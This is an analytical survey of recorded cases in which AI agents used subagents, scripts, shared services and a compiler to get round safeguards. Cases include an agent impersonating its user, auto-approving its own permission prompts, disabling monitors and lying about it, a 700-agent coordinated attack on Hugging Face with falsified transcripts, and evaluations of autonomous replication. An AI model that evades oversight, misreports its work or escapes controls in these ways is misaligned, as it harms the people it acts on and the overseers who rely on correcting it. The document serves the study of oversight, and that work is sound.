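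For this to work, the harness must record each agent's parent in its transcript. Otherwise, nobody can tell which of a day's 2,100 transcripts belong together. It must also log every message between agents, including those between siblings or between sessions that share a task list. Claude Code already labels a child's messages with the call that started it, but other systems may have no such link. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) warns that systems that divide up their planning lack a central collection of records, whereas a single agent can log all of its own planning.

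Reid and colleagues propose that agents attach a readable form to every handover, giving the sender, the receiver, the task and its purpose. They also propose giving reviewers a diagram of which agents sent information to which others. An operator can test whether the forms and diagram help by asking reviewers to reconstruct what happened in some finished jobs, then measuring how long they take and which handovers they miss.

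A merged record can be too long for the monitor to read. If each of 21 agents leaves a transcript of 50,000 tokens, the merged record is more than a million tokens long. The monitor could divide the reading among its own subagents, but it would then depend on summaries, as the parent did. It could read less by starting with the messages between agents. A parent with 20 children exchanges at least 40 messages with them, a task description and an answer for each child. At 500 tokens each, these total 20,000 tokens, which a model can read in one go before deciding which transcripts to open. It should also open some at random, since a misleading message could lead it to skip the transcript that matters.

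None of this works for agents that the operator doesn't control. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* treats such an agent as a black box, so the monitor sees only its incoming and outgoing messages. Teams within one company can agree to share their records, but an outside service has little reason to share its own, and a script that an agent has left running produces no reasoning to read. In these cases, operators need evidence from outside the transcripts. Casar's office asked Anthropic for such evidence, including network logs, which can show that one machine contacted another even if no agent mentioned it.

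### When delegation makes plans easier to read

Dividing the work can also help a monitor. A single agent can carry a plan from one step to the next without writing it down, but a parent agent has to describe what it wants an ordinary subagent to do, and the monitor can read that description.

How useful this is depends on how much single agents already write down. Reid and colleagues note that a model's written reasoning doesn't always match the strategy it follows, although some tasks are too hard for a model to solve without writing out certain steps. Anthropic had a model check about 1,600 transcripts of research agents, and it found attempts to cheat in 39 of them. The company was cautiously optimistic that it had caught most of the cheating, because the agents' misbehaviour still tended to appear in their reasoning. But a monitor that relies on written reasoning would have trouble finding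 cheating that doesn't appear there, so the 39 cases don't show whether most of the cheating was caught.

Monitoring the messages between agents also has limits. A parent can ask for an edit without saying why, and a fork, which starts with a copy of the parent's conversation, needs less explanation than an ordinary child. Reid and colleagues warn that training agents to be efficient could lead them to communicate in ways that people can't follow, and that using a monitor's scores as a training signal could teach them to avoid the monitor. They recommend keeping those scores out of training.

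A model's reasoning can mislead a monitor even when it is written in plain language. In the most serious of Anthropic's four incidents, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library while repeatedly writing that it was in a simulation. Anthropic later ran new monitors over the three incidents it had first disclosed. The monitors that read the model's reasoning afterwards caught the other two incidents but missed this one, because the reasoning led them to classify the environment as not real.

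Anthropic also showed the results of individual tool calls from that incident to fresh instances of the same model, without the preceding conversation. These instances were much more likely to recognise a real system. A monitor that reads a whole tree also reads any justification the parent has built up, and may accept it. It could therefore be worth running a second monitor that checks each child separately and sees only its actions and results. That monitor would miss harm divided among several agents, but the parent's reasoning could not influence its judgement.

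## Recorded cases of agents using helpers to get round a restriction

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, describes one of the clearest cases of an agent using a helper to try to get round a restriction. A user at Anthropic told the agent to "post" a code review that the user had not written. The agent passed the job to a subagent, which refused to post anything without a direct order from the user. In its reasoning, the agent noted that the subagent had refused because a message from another agent doesn't count as consent. It then tried to start a second subagent with a message in which it claimed to be the user and to have written the review. The reviewing model in Claude Code's auto mode blocked the command.

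The first subagent behaved as its developer would want, but its refusal didn't bind other subagents, and a new one would have started with no record of it. An agent that can start a new instance after every refusal can keep asking until one agrees, unless something outside the instances stops it, as auto mode did here.

### Deliberate and incidental escape

An agent escapes a limit deliberately if it seeks a helper because of the limit, and incidentally if it would have delegated the work anyway and the helper happens not to be under the same limit. The result can be the same, but only a deliberate escape shows that an agent will look for a way round a limit.

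The order of events is usually the best evidence of whether an agent used a helper to get round a restriction. In the code review case, the refusal came first, the agent reasoned about it, and the new request differed in exactly the respect that had caused it, which is hard to explain as ordinary delegation. By contrast, nothing is known to have blocked the agent on Anthropic's computing cluster before it started subagents without permission checks, so its escape looks incidental.

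Anthropic also found Fable 5.1 writing scripts to launch agents with permission checks switched off, while auto mode was reviewing Fable 5.1's own actions. In the one instance the company describes, a user had asked the agent to debug some new tools, and it tried to launch another agent to test them. Auto mode blocked this too. It is unclear from the description whether the agent wanted to avoid the checks or just picked a convenient setting for an unattended test.

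Having subagents inherit their parent's limits by default prevents most incidental escapes, because in those cases the agent isn't trying to get round its limits. An agent that escapes deliberately may respond to the inherited limits as it did to the original ones, by looking for another helper.

### Trying again after a refusal

In April 2026, Anthropic reported several similar incidents with Claude Mythos Preview, nearly all involving early versions that the company was using internally. In one, auto mode stopped the agent from launching a subprocess with higher permissions. The agent acknowledged that the block was appropriate, then disguised the higher permissions and tried again. Auto mode blocked that attempt too.

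Another early version was blocked from launching an agent with no permission checks. It then started one with the default checks, which require a person to approve certain actions, and wrote a script to give those approvals automatically in the person's place. This seems to have worked, since Anthropic mentions no further block.

Agents can also use ordinary programs as helpers. During an outage of the model that reviews actions in auto mode, a near-final version of Fable 5.1 wrote a script that would run commands for it in future outages. It saved the method as a skill, a set of instructions that later sessions can load. The outage had stopped ordinary work, so it is understandable that the agent tried to continue. But the script could have run commands that the reviewer would have blocked, and later instances could have loaded the workaround without ever having encountered an outage.

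The most complete escape in the September system card involved a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run. One of Anthropic's outside partners had put Fable 5.1 in a sandbox but let it submit code to a compiler outside it. In one of thousands of trials, the model used a weakness in this arrangement to obtain files from outside the sandbox. The compiler acted as a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its own access on behalf of something that lacks it. The partner then searched its older records and found that Fable 5 had done the same.

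Anthropic rates the incident as low severity. The model didn't hide what it had done, changed nothing outside the evaluation and didn't appear to be looking for weaknesses. The incident is a borderline case of deliberate escape, because the model had a legitimate reason to use the compiler but then took advantage of what it found there.

### OpenAI's reports

In March 2026, OpenAI listed "calling other versions of themselves to bypass restrictions" among the behaviours it had found while monitoring its internal coding agents. The wording describes deliberate escape, but the list doesn't include which models or restrictions were involved, how often this happened or what the outcome was. It is therefore good evidence only that the behaviour occurred in real work.

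CNA's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* reports that OpenAI said in October it had seen several cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off. The article doesn't specify what the software was, but if it included other agents, those helpers ran outside OpenAI's monitoring.

The same article describes two incidents in which agents weakened monitoring without any known helper. An agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol had been told not to send messages on the workplace chat service. While repairing a testing system, it switched off alerts meant for the security team. Three days later, a GPT-6 Astra agent removed its own monitor while copying code from another project, then told the programmer it had not. The first agent may have read its instruction too literally. The second agent's denial makes its action harder to excuse, although an agent can also misreport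 its work by mistake.

### A manager that would not accept a refusal

In *Emergent Cyber Behavior*, Irregular, a company that tests the cybersecurity abilities of AI models, describes a case it produced under controlled conditions. A lead agent planned research for a fictional company and delegated it to an analyst agent, which could run code and log in to the company's internal wiki. A user asked when the chief executive would step down and who would take over. The answer was in a report that only administrators could open.

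The analyst tried to open the report, got an "access denied" message and apologised to the lead agent for failing. The lead agent demanded, in increasingly heated language, that it try again, and made up a claim that the board was furious. It then ordered the analyst to exploit weaknesses in the system. The analyst found one, gained administrator access and returned the answer.

Irregular had not told either agent to break into anything, but it had told the lead agent "Do not take no for an answer!" and instructed it to have analysts work creatively around obstacles. The company argues that designers commonly write prompts in this style because such prompts make agents more successful. That is plausible, but the lead agent was still partly following instructions.

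Here, unlike in the loophole, delegation gave the lead agent no extra permission, because the analyst's account had no right to open the report. Instead, the lead agent pressured an agent that had already stopped. Such pressure can also come from a prompt, as in a second scenario where Irregular told a single agent that its file downloads were urgent. When security software blocked a download, the agent usually gave up, but in some runs it persisted, and in one it switched the software off and completed the download.

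### An early case from 2024

The AI Scientist, which the Japanese company Sakana AI presented in August 2024, is often cited as an early example. It used language models to devise, code and run machine-learning experiments. In one run, it wrote code that relaunched the program, and processes multiplied until the researchers intervened. In other runs, when an experiment exceeded its time limit, it tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiment faster.

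Sakana reported these as separate incidents, though people sometimes tell them as one story in which the system copied itself to gain time. The relaunch created helpers but is not known to have got round any limit, and the attempt to extend the time limit involved no helper. Two years ago, then, a system with very little sandboxing both created helpers and tried to get round a limit, but the incidents don't show that it used helpers to do so.

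### The cases against the four conditions

The loophole exists only if the limit names one agent, that agent can get a helper to act, nobody counts the helper's actions against the agent, and the arrangement brings some gain. The table shows whether each case met these conditions. "Not tested" means that the attempt was blocked too early to tell whether the condition was met.

| Case | Limit | Helper | Stated frequency | Did it work? | Limit on one agent? | Helper acted? | Acts not charged? | Would the agent gain? |
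|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist relaunch, 2024 | None reported | Copies of its program | One run | Copies ran until people intervened | No | Yes | No limit to apply | No |
| OpenAI coding agents, March 2026 | Not specified | Other instances | None given | Not stated | Unclear | Yes | Unclear | Unclear |
| Early Mythos Preview, disguised permissions | No higher permissions | Subprocess | Under 0.001% of interactions, with other cover-ups | No, blocked twice | Yes | No | Not tested | Yes |
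| Early Mythos Preview, automatic approval | A person approves certain actions | New agent and a script | Under 0.01% of completions | Apparently | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fable 5.1, posing as the user | User's consent | Second subagent | Under 0.01% of completions, with other workarounds | No, blocked | Yes | No | Not tested | Yes |
| Fable 5.1, agents without checks | Review of actions | New agent | Under 0.001% of completions | No, in the one case described | Yes | No | Not tested | Unclear |
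| Near-final Fable 5.1, outage | Review of actions | Script | Under 0.01% of completions, with other workarounds | Script saved, later use not stated | Yes | Unclear | Probably | Yes |
| Fable 5.1, files outside the sandbox | Sandbox | Compiler | One of thousands of trials | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Irregular's lead agent | Access rights on the wiki | Analyst agent | Several runs | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
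| OpenAI agents launching software, October 2026 | Monitoring | Software of an unstated kind | Several cases | Software launched unmonitored | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Unclear |

Only the compiler case and the automatic approvals case clearly meet all four conditions. The helper in the compiler case wasn't an agent, as one would expect from Armstrong's example of the boulder.

The three blocked attempts all failed at the second condition. Auto mode reviewed the parent's request to start the helper, so it never had to track what the helper would do afterwards. It could block each request because the request passed through the harness and its purpose was visible: it either asked for higher permissions or attributed to the user something the user had not said. A reviewer would have less to notice in a request for an ordinary subagent whose task description left out a restriction.

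### What the agents were trying to do

Both companies attribute most of this behaviour to eagerness to finish the job. OpenAI said in March that its models could be too keen to work around restrictions to achieve a user's goal, especially when the request inadvertently encouraged it. It had seen no evidence of motives beyond the task, such as self-preservation or scheming. Anthropic was "fairly confident" that the Mythos Preview incidents were attempts to complete a user's task by unwanted means, and it gave the same explanation for Fable 5.1.

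According to Anthropic, Mythos Preview most often tried to get round restrictions when it lacked access that the task required, or when an outage or bug prevented it from finishing. This supports the view that it was trying to complete its tasks, since an agent that wanted freedom from oversight for its own sake would presumably also try when nothing was blocking its work. However, this argument covers only the attempts that Anthropic detected, and an agent with a hidden aim would have more reason to avoid detection.

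The wording of OpenAI's statement was also too broad. One of its agents received hundreds of identical automated requests for the time and began replying with instructions that included deleting the user's files. OpenAI attributed this to extreme confusion, while some readers thought the model was trying to make the requests stop. In neither explanation was the agent trying to complete the task. An OpenAI employee who worked on the monitoring accepted that the statement could have been clearer. The employee said the main point was that the models' goals seemed short-sighted, in that they don't appear to care what happens long after the task is over.

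An agent can knowingly break a rule while pursuing the user's task. Anthropic examined the internal activity of early versions of Mythos Preview during episodes in which they concealed rule-breaking. It found patterns associated with concealment and strategic manipulation, even where the written reasoning was ambiguous. The agent that disguised its request for higher permissions had already agreed with the block, so explaining the rule more clearly would probably not have stopped it.

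CNA reports that OpenAI is still trying to determine whether the October incidents happened because its models were overzealous in following instructions or because they have a particular tendency to evade monitoring.

An agent whose only goal is to finish its task is less worrying than one with a hidden plan, because it should stop once the task is done. But it can still use a helper to get round a restriction. Armstrong's robot, for example, built a helper even though its only goal was the blue button.

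### What the numbers cannot show

Most of these frequencies are shares of completions, so the rate per job can be much higher. A completion is normally one response from the model, and a job can take many. If a parent agent and 20 subagents each make 50 responses, the job takes 1,050. If 0.01 per cent of responses involved an attempt to get round a restriction, there would be about one attempt in every ten such jobs. The true rate could be far lower, since Anthropic gives only upper limits.

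Those upper limits also combine cases with and without helpers. The figure of 0.01 per cent that includes Fable 5.1 posing as the user also includes a case with no helper, in which the agent invented a quotation from the user to satisfy an approval check. Anthropic reports a similar upper limit for attempts by Claude Opus 5 to get round safety classifiers or network restrictions, without separating out any that used helpers. OpenAI gives a clearer denominator. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, but this comparison doesn't separate out cases involving helpers either.

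Nearly all the cases come from the companies that built the models, and those companies also chose the examples. Irregular is independent, but it designed its scenarios to find out whether such behaviour could occur. Successes in several runs don't give a rate unless the number of failures is also known.

Detection is uneven too. Anthropic wrote that the attempts its monitoring found in Mythos Preview were never subtle, which is hard to reconcile with the disguised request for permissions. The model may not make subtle attempts, or the monitors may not catch them. The company's 24-hour test before internal release missed the most worrying behaviour, partly because long, realistic sessions are difficult to simulate. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic acknowledges that its automated audit has relatively thin coverage of situations with several agents, and the outside partner discovered the compiler incident.

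Anthropic thinks Fable 5.1 may be slightly more likely than its predecessor to distort the user's wishes when instructing subagents. But the company had also changed its safeguards and its instructions for subagents, and either change could explain the difference.

The most useful figure would be the share of blocked agents that then seek a helper, but neither company gives the number of blocks. If a restriction blocked one response in a thousand, and one response in ten thousand involved a search for a helper, a tenth of all blocks would lead to an attempt. Agents may also respond very differently when many of them meet the same obstacle. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents that had found a way to communicate took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

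## The Hugging Face incident of July 2026: isolated agents pooling their limits

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents in parallel on a cybersecurity test. It intended each agent to work alone, but some found a way to communicate, and about 700 attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had launched the agents separately, so none had spawned another, but they still got past OpenAI's limits on each agent by pooling what each had.

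Most of the public evidence comes from two accounts published on 26 August. One is the investigation by METR and Redwood Research, another organisation that studies risks from AI. The other is OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which summarises the company's longer technical report.

### A test that some agents could not pass

The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent software with a known vulnerability, which the agent must exploit to retrieve a "flag", a hidden piece of data that proves it succeeded. Each agent had its own task, sandbox and budget, and some budgets were large enough for several days of work. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full capabilities, so it left out many of the safeguards it uses in its products. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate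 with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks have no proper solution because the vulnerability cannot yield the flag. OpenAI found that its models had never correctly answered 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22 per cent. Its figure may be lower because a model can sometimes get the right flag by another route. These 198 tasks made up 93 per cent of those that agents discussed on their message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Agents that could reason for longer were also more likely to join the board.

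### The message board

The agents had no approved way to message one another, but they all installed software from the same internal service, which did not isolate its users from one another. Late on 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible used this service to leave a request for help, which required no more access than installing a software package. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

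Agents in training runs had begun leaving notes in the same service in May. On 27 June, OpenAI's security staff traced unusual network activity to a test in which agents were using the service as a message board, but decided they didn't need to stop the run. After an outage a week later, the company rebuilt the service, which erased the messages. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents were communicating again by the following afternoon.

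Within hours of starting the new board, agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without solving it. They hesitated to submit these flags because ExploitGym's paper had led them to expect a scorer that would check their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. They spent days looking for ways to fool this check, but OpenAI's version of the test didn't include it. According to METR, the agents could have earned a perfect score just by submitting the flags.

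The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this search. Agents hoped that the company's systems held records of earlier test runs, or other clues to how the scorer worked. METR's investigators had a model classify the motives of 100 agents that took part during the busiest hour. It labelled 97 as interested in the scorer and 21 as interested in helping other agents, and gave many of them several motives. Of the 533 agents that had already been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90 per cent took part, though some only briefly.

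### How the agents divided the work

On the morning of 9 July, a new agent joined the board with the same task as the agent that had started the board, but a much larger budget. The older agent sent it a file of notes and let it take over the research. The new agent reasoned, "We should build [a way to delegate], not own everything." It became a leading coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments to other agents.

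METR estimates that this coordinator sent about 10 per cent of all assignments on the board while it was active. Its share fell from about 20 per cent on 9 July to about 5 per cent on 11 July, when other coordinators took charge of the attack. These figures are rough because the investigators had to combine two ways of deciding which messages were assignments.

The coordinator's influence went beyond its own messages because agents that accepted work often passed parts of it on. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had at some point received work that traced back to the coordinator. Because the sample was small, the true share could be anywhere from about 17 to 48 per cent.

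A diagram of these assignments would look much like an agent tree, but no harness enforced that structure. An agent could ignore an assignment, take work from several coordinators or start giving out work itself. The agents developed customs to cope with this, such as writing "HOLD" to ask others to wait and "VETO" to object to a plan. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, at least 19 agents began signing some of their messages cryptographically.

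These customs did not always work. One agent announced a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it and then went ahead. OpenAI describes agents that blocked one another's work and ignored requests to pause.

An agent could also override another agent's doubts by messaging it. One agent paused because it reasoned that it should not run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The hesitant agent took this as authorisation, and so was less careful than the Claude subagent in the code review case.

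A few of OpenAI's agents judged the attack unethical and refused to take part, and one vetoed a plan to email the owner of a dataset. But METR found no agent that tried to alert a person, and only three to six that considered it.

### What the group could do that one agent could not

A per-agent budget limits how much work one agent can do, but not how much work many agents can put into one project. Suppose OpenAI gives 1,200 agents two days each and expects each agent to work only on its own task. If the agents pool their time, one project could receive all 2,400 agent-days instead of two. A shared budget, which stops spawning from multiplying the total, would not have prevented this kind of pooling, because the agents can pool their time without exceeding the total OpenAI allowed.

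Agents with little budget left were useful to the others. The coordinator assigned some long-running agents as recruiters to find agents near the end of their budgets and persuade them to run experiments that might ruin the recruits' own tasks. An agent working alone would learn nothing from an experiment that ended its run, but the other agents could watch what happened on the board. In one early case, an agent volunteered for a test that might permanently crash its own environment. Its transcript ends just after the experiment, and it never reported back. Within about ten minutes, other agents were warning everyone not to repeat the test.

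Recruitment could involve pressure. An agent that had promised to take part in one experiment tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent urged it to keep its promise, arguing that its own task was already lost and that the result could "save" hundreds of others. A third agent still had a very large budget when others told it to sacrifice its run. It agreed, reasoning that its chance of success was probably near zero. The investigators did not establish how either experiment ended.

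An agent's run ends when it submits its answer, so it cannot see how the scorer handles that answer. To get around this, some agents also left behind programs that would send information to the board once scoring began. Many of these attempts failed or set off false alarms, but one program sent back the beginning of the command that ran the scorer. A dozen or more agents seem to have offered suggestions or files for that attempt. The agent that had thought of the idea decided that the risk to its own task was too high and deleted its program minutes before submitting.

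Such a program is a helper like Armstrong's boulder, but the agent that sets it up finishes before the information arrives, so only other agents can benefit.

| Limit on each agent | How the group got past it |
|---|---|
| Budget | Agents handed unfinished work to others that had more budget left |
| One attempt at its task | Volunteers risked their attempts so that others could learn from the result |
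| No information after submitting | Programs reported to the board after the agent had finished |
| Access only to its own sandbox and approved services | Agents posted credentials and tools that others could use |

The group's work also remained usable after its agents had stopped. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that a model had identified as the attack's most important coordinators. METR suspects that some outside process ended their runs, but does not know which. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. Six days later, according to OpenAI, agents running a different model in a separate test found material that earlier agents had left in the shared service and used it to regain administrator access to that service. To stop a group like this, an operator has to remove what the agents have stored as well as end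 their runs.

### Why a ban on spawning would not have helped

In some training and tests, OpenAI gives agents an official tool for launching subagents and exchanging messages with them. The agents on the message board instead found agents that OpenAI had already launched for other tasks. Spawning controls take effect when a parent asks to launch a subagent. No agent did so here, so a ban on spawning would not have applied, and neither would a limit on the depth of the tree or a rule that a parent may grant only the permissions it holds.

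Isolation was the limit that did apply, and it failed because the agents shared a service that was not built to separate its users. Giving each agent its own copy of the service would have closed that channel. But METR found that agents had also exchanged files through outside websites, which they could reach only after breaking the limit on internet access.

OpenAI believes the agents' habit of improvising channels began when they were trained on the official tool, where collaboration helped them succeed. If so, teaching agents to work with subagents may also make them more inclined to look for helpers that no harness has recorded.

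The incident clearly meets three of the four conditions for the loophole. OpenAI set budgets for individual agents. Agents got others to act for them through assignments and recruitment. When an experiment failed, the volunteer lost its task, while the agent that requested the experiment lost nothing.

It is much less clear whether any agent gained. By 13 July, the group had found no general way to fool the scorer, and it had never needed one. But the agents expected to gain, which gave them a reason to seek help even if they were wrong. The volunteers fit Armstrong's argument less well, because his robot builds a helper that has no task of its own to lose, while the volunteers had to be willing to give up theirs.

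Pooling helps explain how the agents could put so much effort into the attack, but their willingness to attack another company at all is a separate failure that a single agent could have shown. No agent had permission to attack Hugging Face, so, as in Irregular's experiment, passing the work to another agent could not authorize it.

### How reliable the evidence is

Two METR staff members and Redwood's chief scientist spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had about 1,300 transcripts, often many millions of tokens long. They could read only selected parts themselves, so they delegated most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which often managed large trees of subagents. About 5 per cent of the agents in the attack had also run on GPT-5.6 Sol.

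These analysis agents were often unreliable. One missed a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. An agent that reviewed a deceptive change to Hugging Face's code did not make clear that the change was malicious. The investigators checked what they could, but they could not rule out further mistakes or deliberate deception. They also worry that the analysis agents exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the group was.

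In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, agents had altered parts of the record to show a false result or a different action from the one they had taken. All the alterations that METR found were small tests and easy to spot, but larger ones might have been harder to detect. The agents were trying to fool an imagined automated scorer, and METR found only rare and weak signs that they were trying to deceive people. Even so, human investigators later had to rely on these same records.

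The final set of transcripts covers just over 90 per cent of the activity on the board. An earlier set of about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI selected by searching for signs of the intrusion, covered only about 30 per cent of the activity related to the attack.

OpenAI also decided which questions the outside investigators could examine. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. METR gives 26 June as the formal starting date, but nearly all its material dates from 7 July or later. The investigation therefore did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, or the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although METR states that nothing important to its conclusions is missing apart from the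 removals it points out.

It is also uncertain how much the coordination helped. METR believes the group reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability would probably not have reached alone, but concedes that much of the activity may have distracted the agents from their goals. The best evidence that coordination helped is the experiments that ended a volunteer's run, because a lone agent could not have learned from them.

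The evidence is weaker for the attack itself. A single agent found the working credentials and then the first way to extract data from Hugging Face's servers, and hundreds of others joined only afterwards. Other agents had asked for such credentials on the board, so the first agent was not working entirely alone. But nobody has tested how far one persistent agent would have got with the same budget and no board.

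### How serious the incident was

Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, at first thought the incident might be much milder, with a few agents escaping separately or one agent spawning several subagents. After the investigation, she wrote in a personal capacity that it was far more severe than any earlier publicly known case of misaligned behaviour. Compared with a typical case from six months before, in which one agent edited the tests it was supposed to pass, she felt that this incident was more than halfway to an AI takeover.

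Cotra worries that a similar group could establish itself inside an AI company without the staff knowing. It might then interfere with the systems meant to detect it and draw in newer models, gaining control as the company handed over more of its work. She expects agents to be able to take the first step within about six months. The later steps depend on people continuing to supply computers and failing to notice for much longer, and she describes them as plausible rather than certain. Her "halfway" is an impression, not a measurement. She also notes that these agents made little effort to hide from people, though they could easily have done so if they had been trying to fool investigators instead of a scorer.

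OpenAI's technical report gives a less alarming interpretation, calling the incident an "outlier scenario" that resulted from a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents. OpenAI reports that its normal product harness and instructions can make agents more than a hundred times less likely to compromise infrastructure in this test, and that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. These are OpenAI's own results, obtained after it had studied the incident closely. OpenAI still describes the incident as a "warning shot". *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* criticises the company for treating the problem as mostly prosaic.

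A sceptic could go further than OpenAI and argue that the agents had no common purpose beyond passing a test. On this view, training had taught them that persistence and collaboration work, and they applied both where they should have stopped. This fits most of the motives that METR recorded and could explain some of the sacrifices, since several of the volunteers believed their own tasks were already lost. It fits less well with agents that freely shared discoveries that brought them no benefit, unless they collaborated out of habit.

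The attack fits OpenAI's description of a rare event better than the pooling does. Agents had been improvising message boards since May, and they used several channels during the incident. OpenAI's review of one training run found that serious forms of unauthorised communication rose sharply as training went on. METR also mentions reports of improvised message boards among other companies' agents. A developer that launches thousands of agents at once therefore can't assume that they will stay separate just because each has its own task and budget.

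## Evaluations of autonomous replication

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July got help from instances that OpenAI had already started and was paying for, so OpenAI could end all of their runs. OpenAI would have much less control over a copy that an agent had set up on a computer outside the company. Several organisations test how close models are to this kind of autonomous replication.

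To replicate without human help, an agent has to obtain computing power or the money to rent it. It also needs either a copy of the model's weights (the billions of numbers that make up the trained model) or a way to call a model that a company hosts. It then has to install a working copy and keep it running, perhaps while people try to shut it down. Some evaluations test these abilities one at a time, and others ask the agent to complete the whole process.

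### From a subagent to an independent copy

A subagent in the developer's harness is the easiest helper to control because both the operator and the model provider can stop it.

Suppose an agent uses a key to another team's account to run a second instance of the same model. The limits in the agent's own harness do not apply to the second instance, but the other account may have a spending limit, and the provider still monitors the requests. The other team can cancel the key, and the provider can suspend the account.

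A helper can also run on a separate computer without holding any weights. *Personality Self-Replicators*, a post from March 2026, points out that OpenClaw agents differ from one another only in a few text files, about 50 kilobytes in all. The rest is free software and calls to a hosted model. In the post's example, a user asks her agent to copy itself to a rented server. The agent creates the server with her account, installs OpenClaw, transfers the text files and starts the copy. Both agents then have the same instructions and rely on a company's model.

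The difference in size matters because moving a model's weights is slow and conspicuous. The post estimates that a model with 500 billion parameters takes up about a terabyte. A home connection with an upload speed of ten megabits a second would take about nine days to send the weights, but only 0.04 seconds to send the agent's text files. A data centre might have a connection a thousand times faster, which would send the weights in about 13 minutes.

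An agent that calls a hosted model still depends on several companies. According to *Personality Self-Replicators*, the hosting company can shut down its server, the model's provider can refuse its requests, and financial companies can cut off its money. Each of these measures might fail, because the agent could move to another host or switch to a different model. If it switches models, the first developer's refusal training also no longer applies.

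An independent copy holds its own weights and runs on hardware that neither the developer nor the operator controls. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from new technology, says in Gulf News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* that nobody can unplug such an AI, because either it pays for its own computing or the people who pay don't realise it is there.

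| Helper | Limits that still hold | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|
| Subagent in the developer's harness | Those the harness applies to it; the provider's rules; the model's training | The operator or the provider |
| Instance reached through another account | That account's limits; the provider's rules; the model's training | The account holder or the provider |
| Copied agent files that call a hosted model | The rules of the host and the provider; the training of whichever model it calls | The hosting company or the provider; whoever pays can cut off its money |
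| Independent copy with its own weights | The model's training | The owner of the computer, after noticing it |

In *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, Sourbut (2026) distinguishes four kinds of rogue activity. He writes that AI systems have already broken into other people's computers and out of their own test environments, but have not fully escaped or infiltrated a developer from inside.

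A copy inside the developer's own systems is harder to place on this scale. The developer owns the computers and can switch them off, but it may not know that the copy exists. According to Albeu's *Mungesa e qasjes së qëndrueshme në serverë*, an Albanian news report, Matthew Gray of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute told TechCrunch that unauthorised replication may be more likely there. The servers and the software for running powerful models are already in place, so an agent would not have to pay for anything or prove its identity to a hosting company.

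### RepliBench

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body of the UK government, published the most detailed set of tests in April 2025. AISI's *RepliBench* explains how its researchers started from the outcome they feared and worked backwards. They asked what an agent would need in order to replicate, then broke each requirement into smaller ones until they reached something they could test. The result was 20 evaluations, each made up of several tasks, which cover four abilities:

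- Obtaining weights: for example, copying a model's weights to another server despite security measures of varying strength.
- Obtaining resources: for example, opening an account with a cloud provider, or getting past a simulated version of the identity check that banks use.
- Replicating onto computers: for example, installing a copy of the agent that can itself install further copies.
- Persisting: for example, setting up a system to coordinate copies across several machines.

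AISI ran the tasks in sandboxes and used simulated versions of banks, cloud providers and other outside services where it could.

None of the seven models tested could complete all the tasks. They were good at tasks with a well-defined interface, such as choosing a suitable server on a provider's website or sending cryptocurrency. They also persuaded some simulated people to give them money. They failed the identity check completely, and had trouble getting past realistic protections on model weights and setting up a copy that would keep running.

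The best model scored above 50 per cent on 15 of the 20 evaluations, or on nine if only the hardest versions count. These are "pass@10" scores, which give the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. A model can reach 50 per cent on this measure while failing most of the time. If each attempt has a 7 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten works is:

1 − 0.93¹⁰ ≈ 0.52

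A pass@10 score is a sensible measure of what a model can do at all, but the 52 per cent figure is seven times the model's success rate on a single attempt.

The most often quoted figures come from AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025). The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time. The comparison covers only 11 of the 20 evaluations, and AISI describes the tasks as simplified versions of real-world ones. Models still did best at the early stages, obtaining computing power and money, and worst at installing copies and keeping them running.

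The 60 per cent figure is an average success rate over separate tasks, not the chance that a model would manage to replicate. If replication took four steps and each had an independent 60 per cent chance of success, an agent would complete all four about 13 per cent of the time. The real figure could be higher, because an agent can often retry a step, or lower, because one failure might alert somebody. The rise is still good evidence of rapid progress, since models became much better at the same tasks in little more than two years.

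### The Fudan experiments

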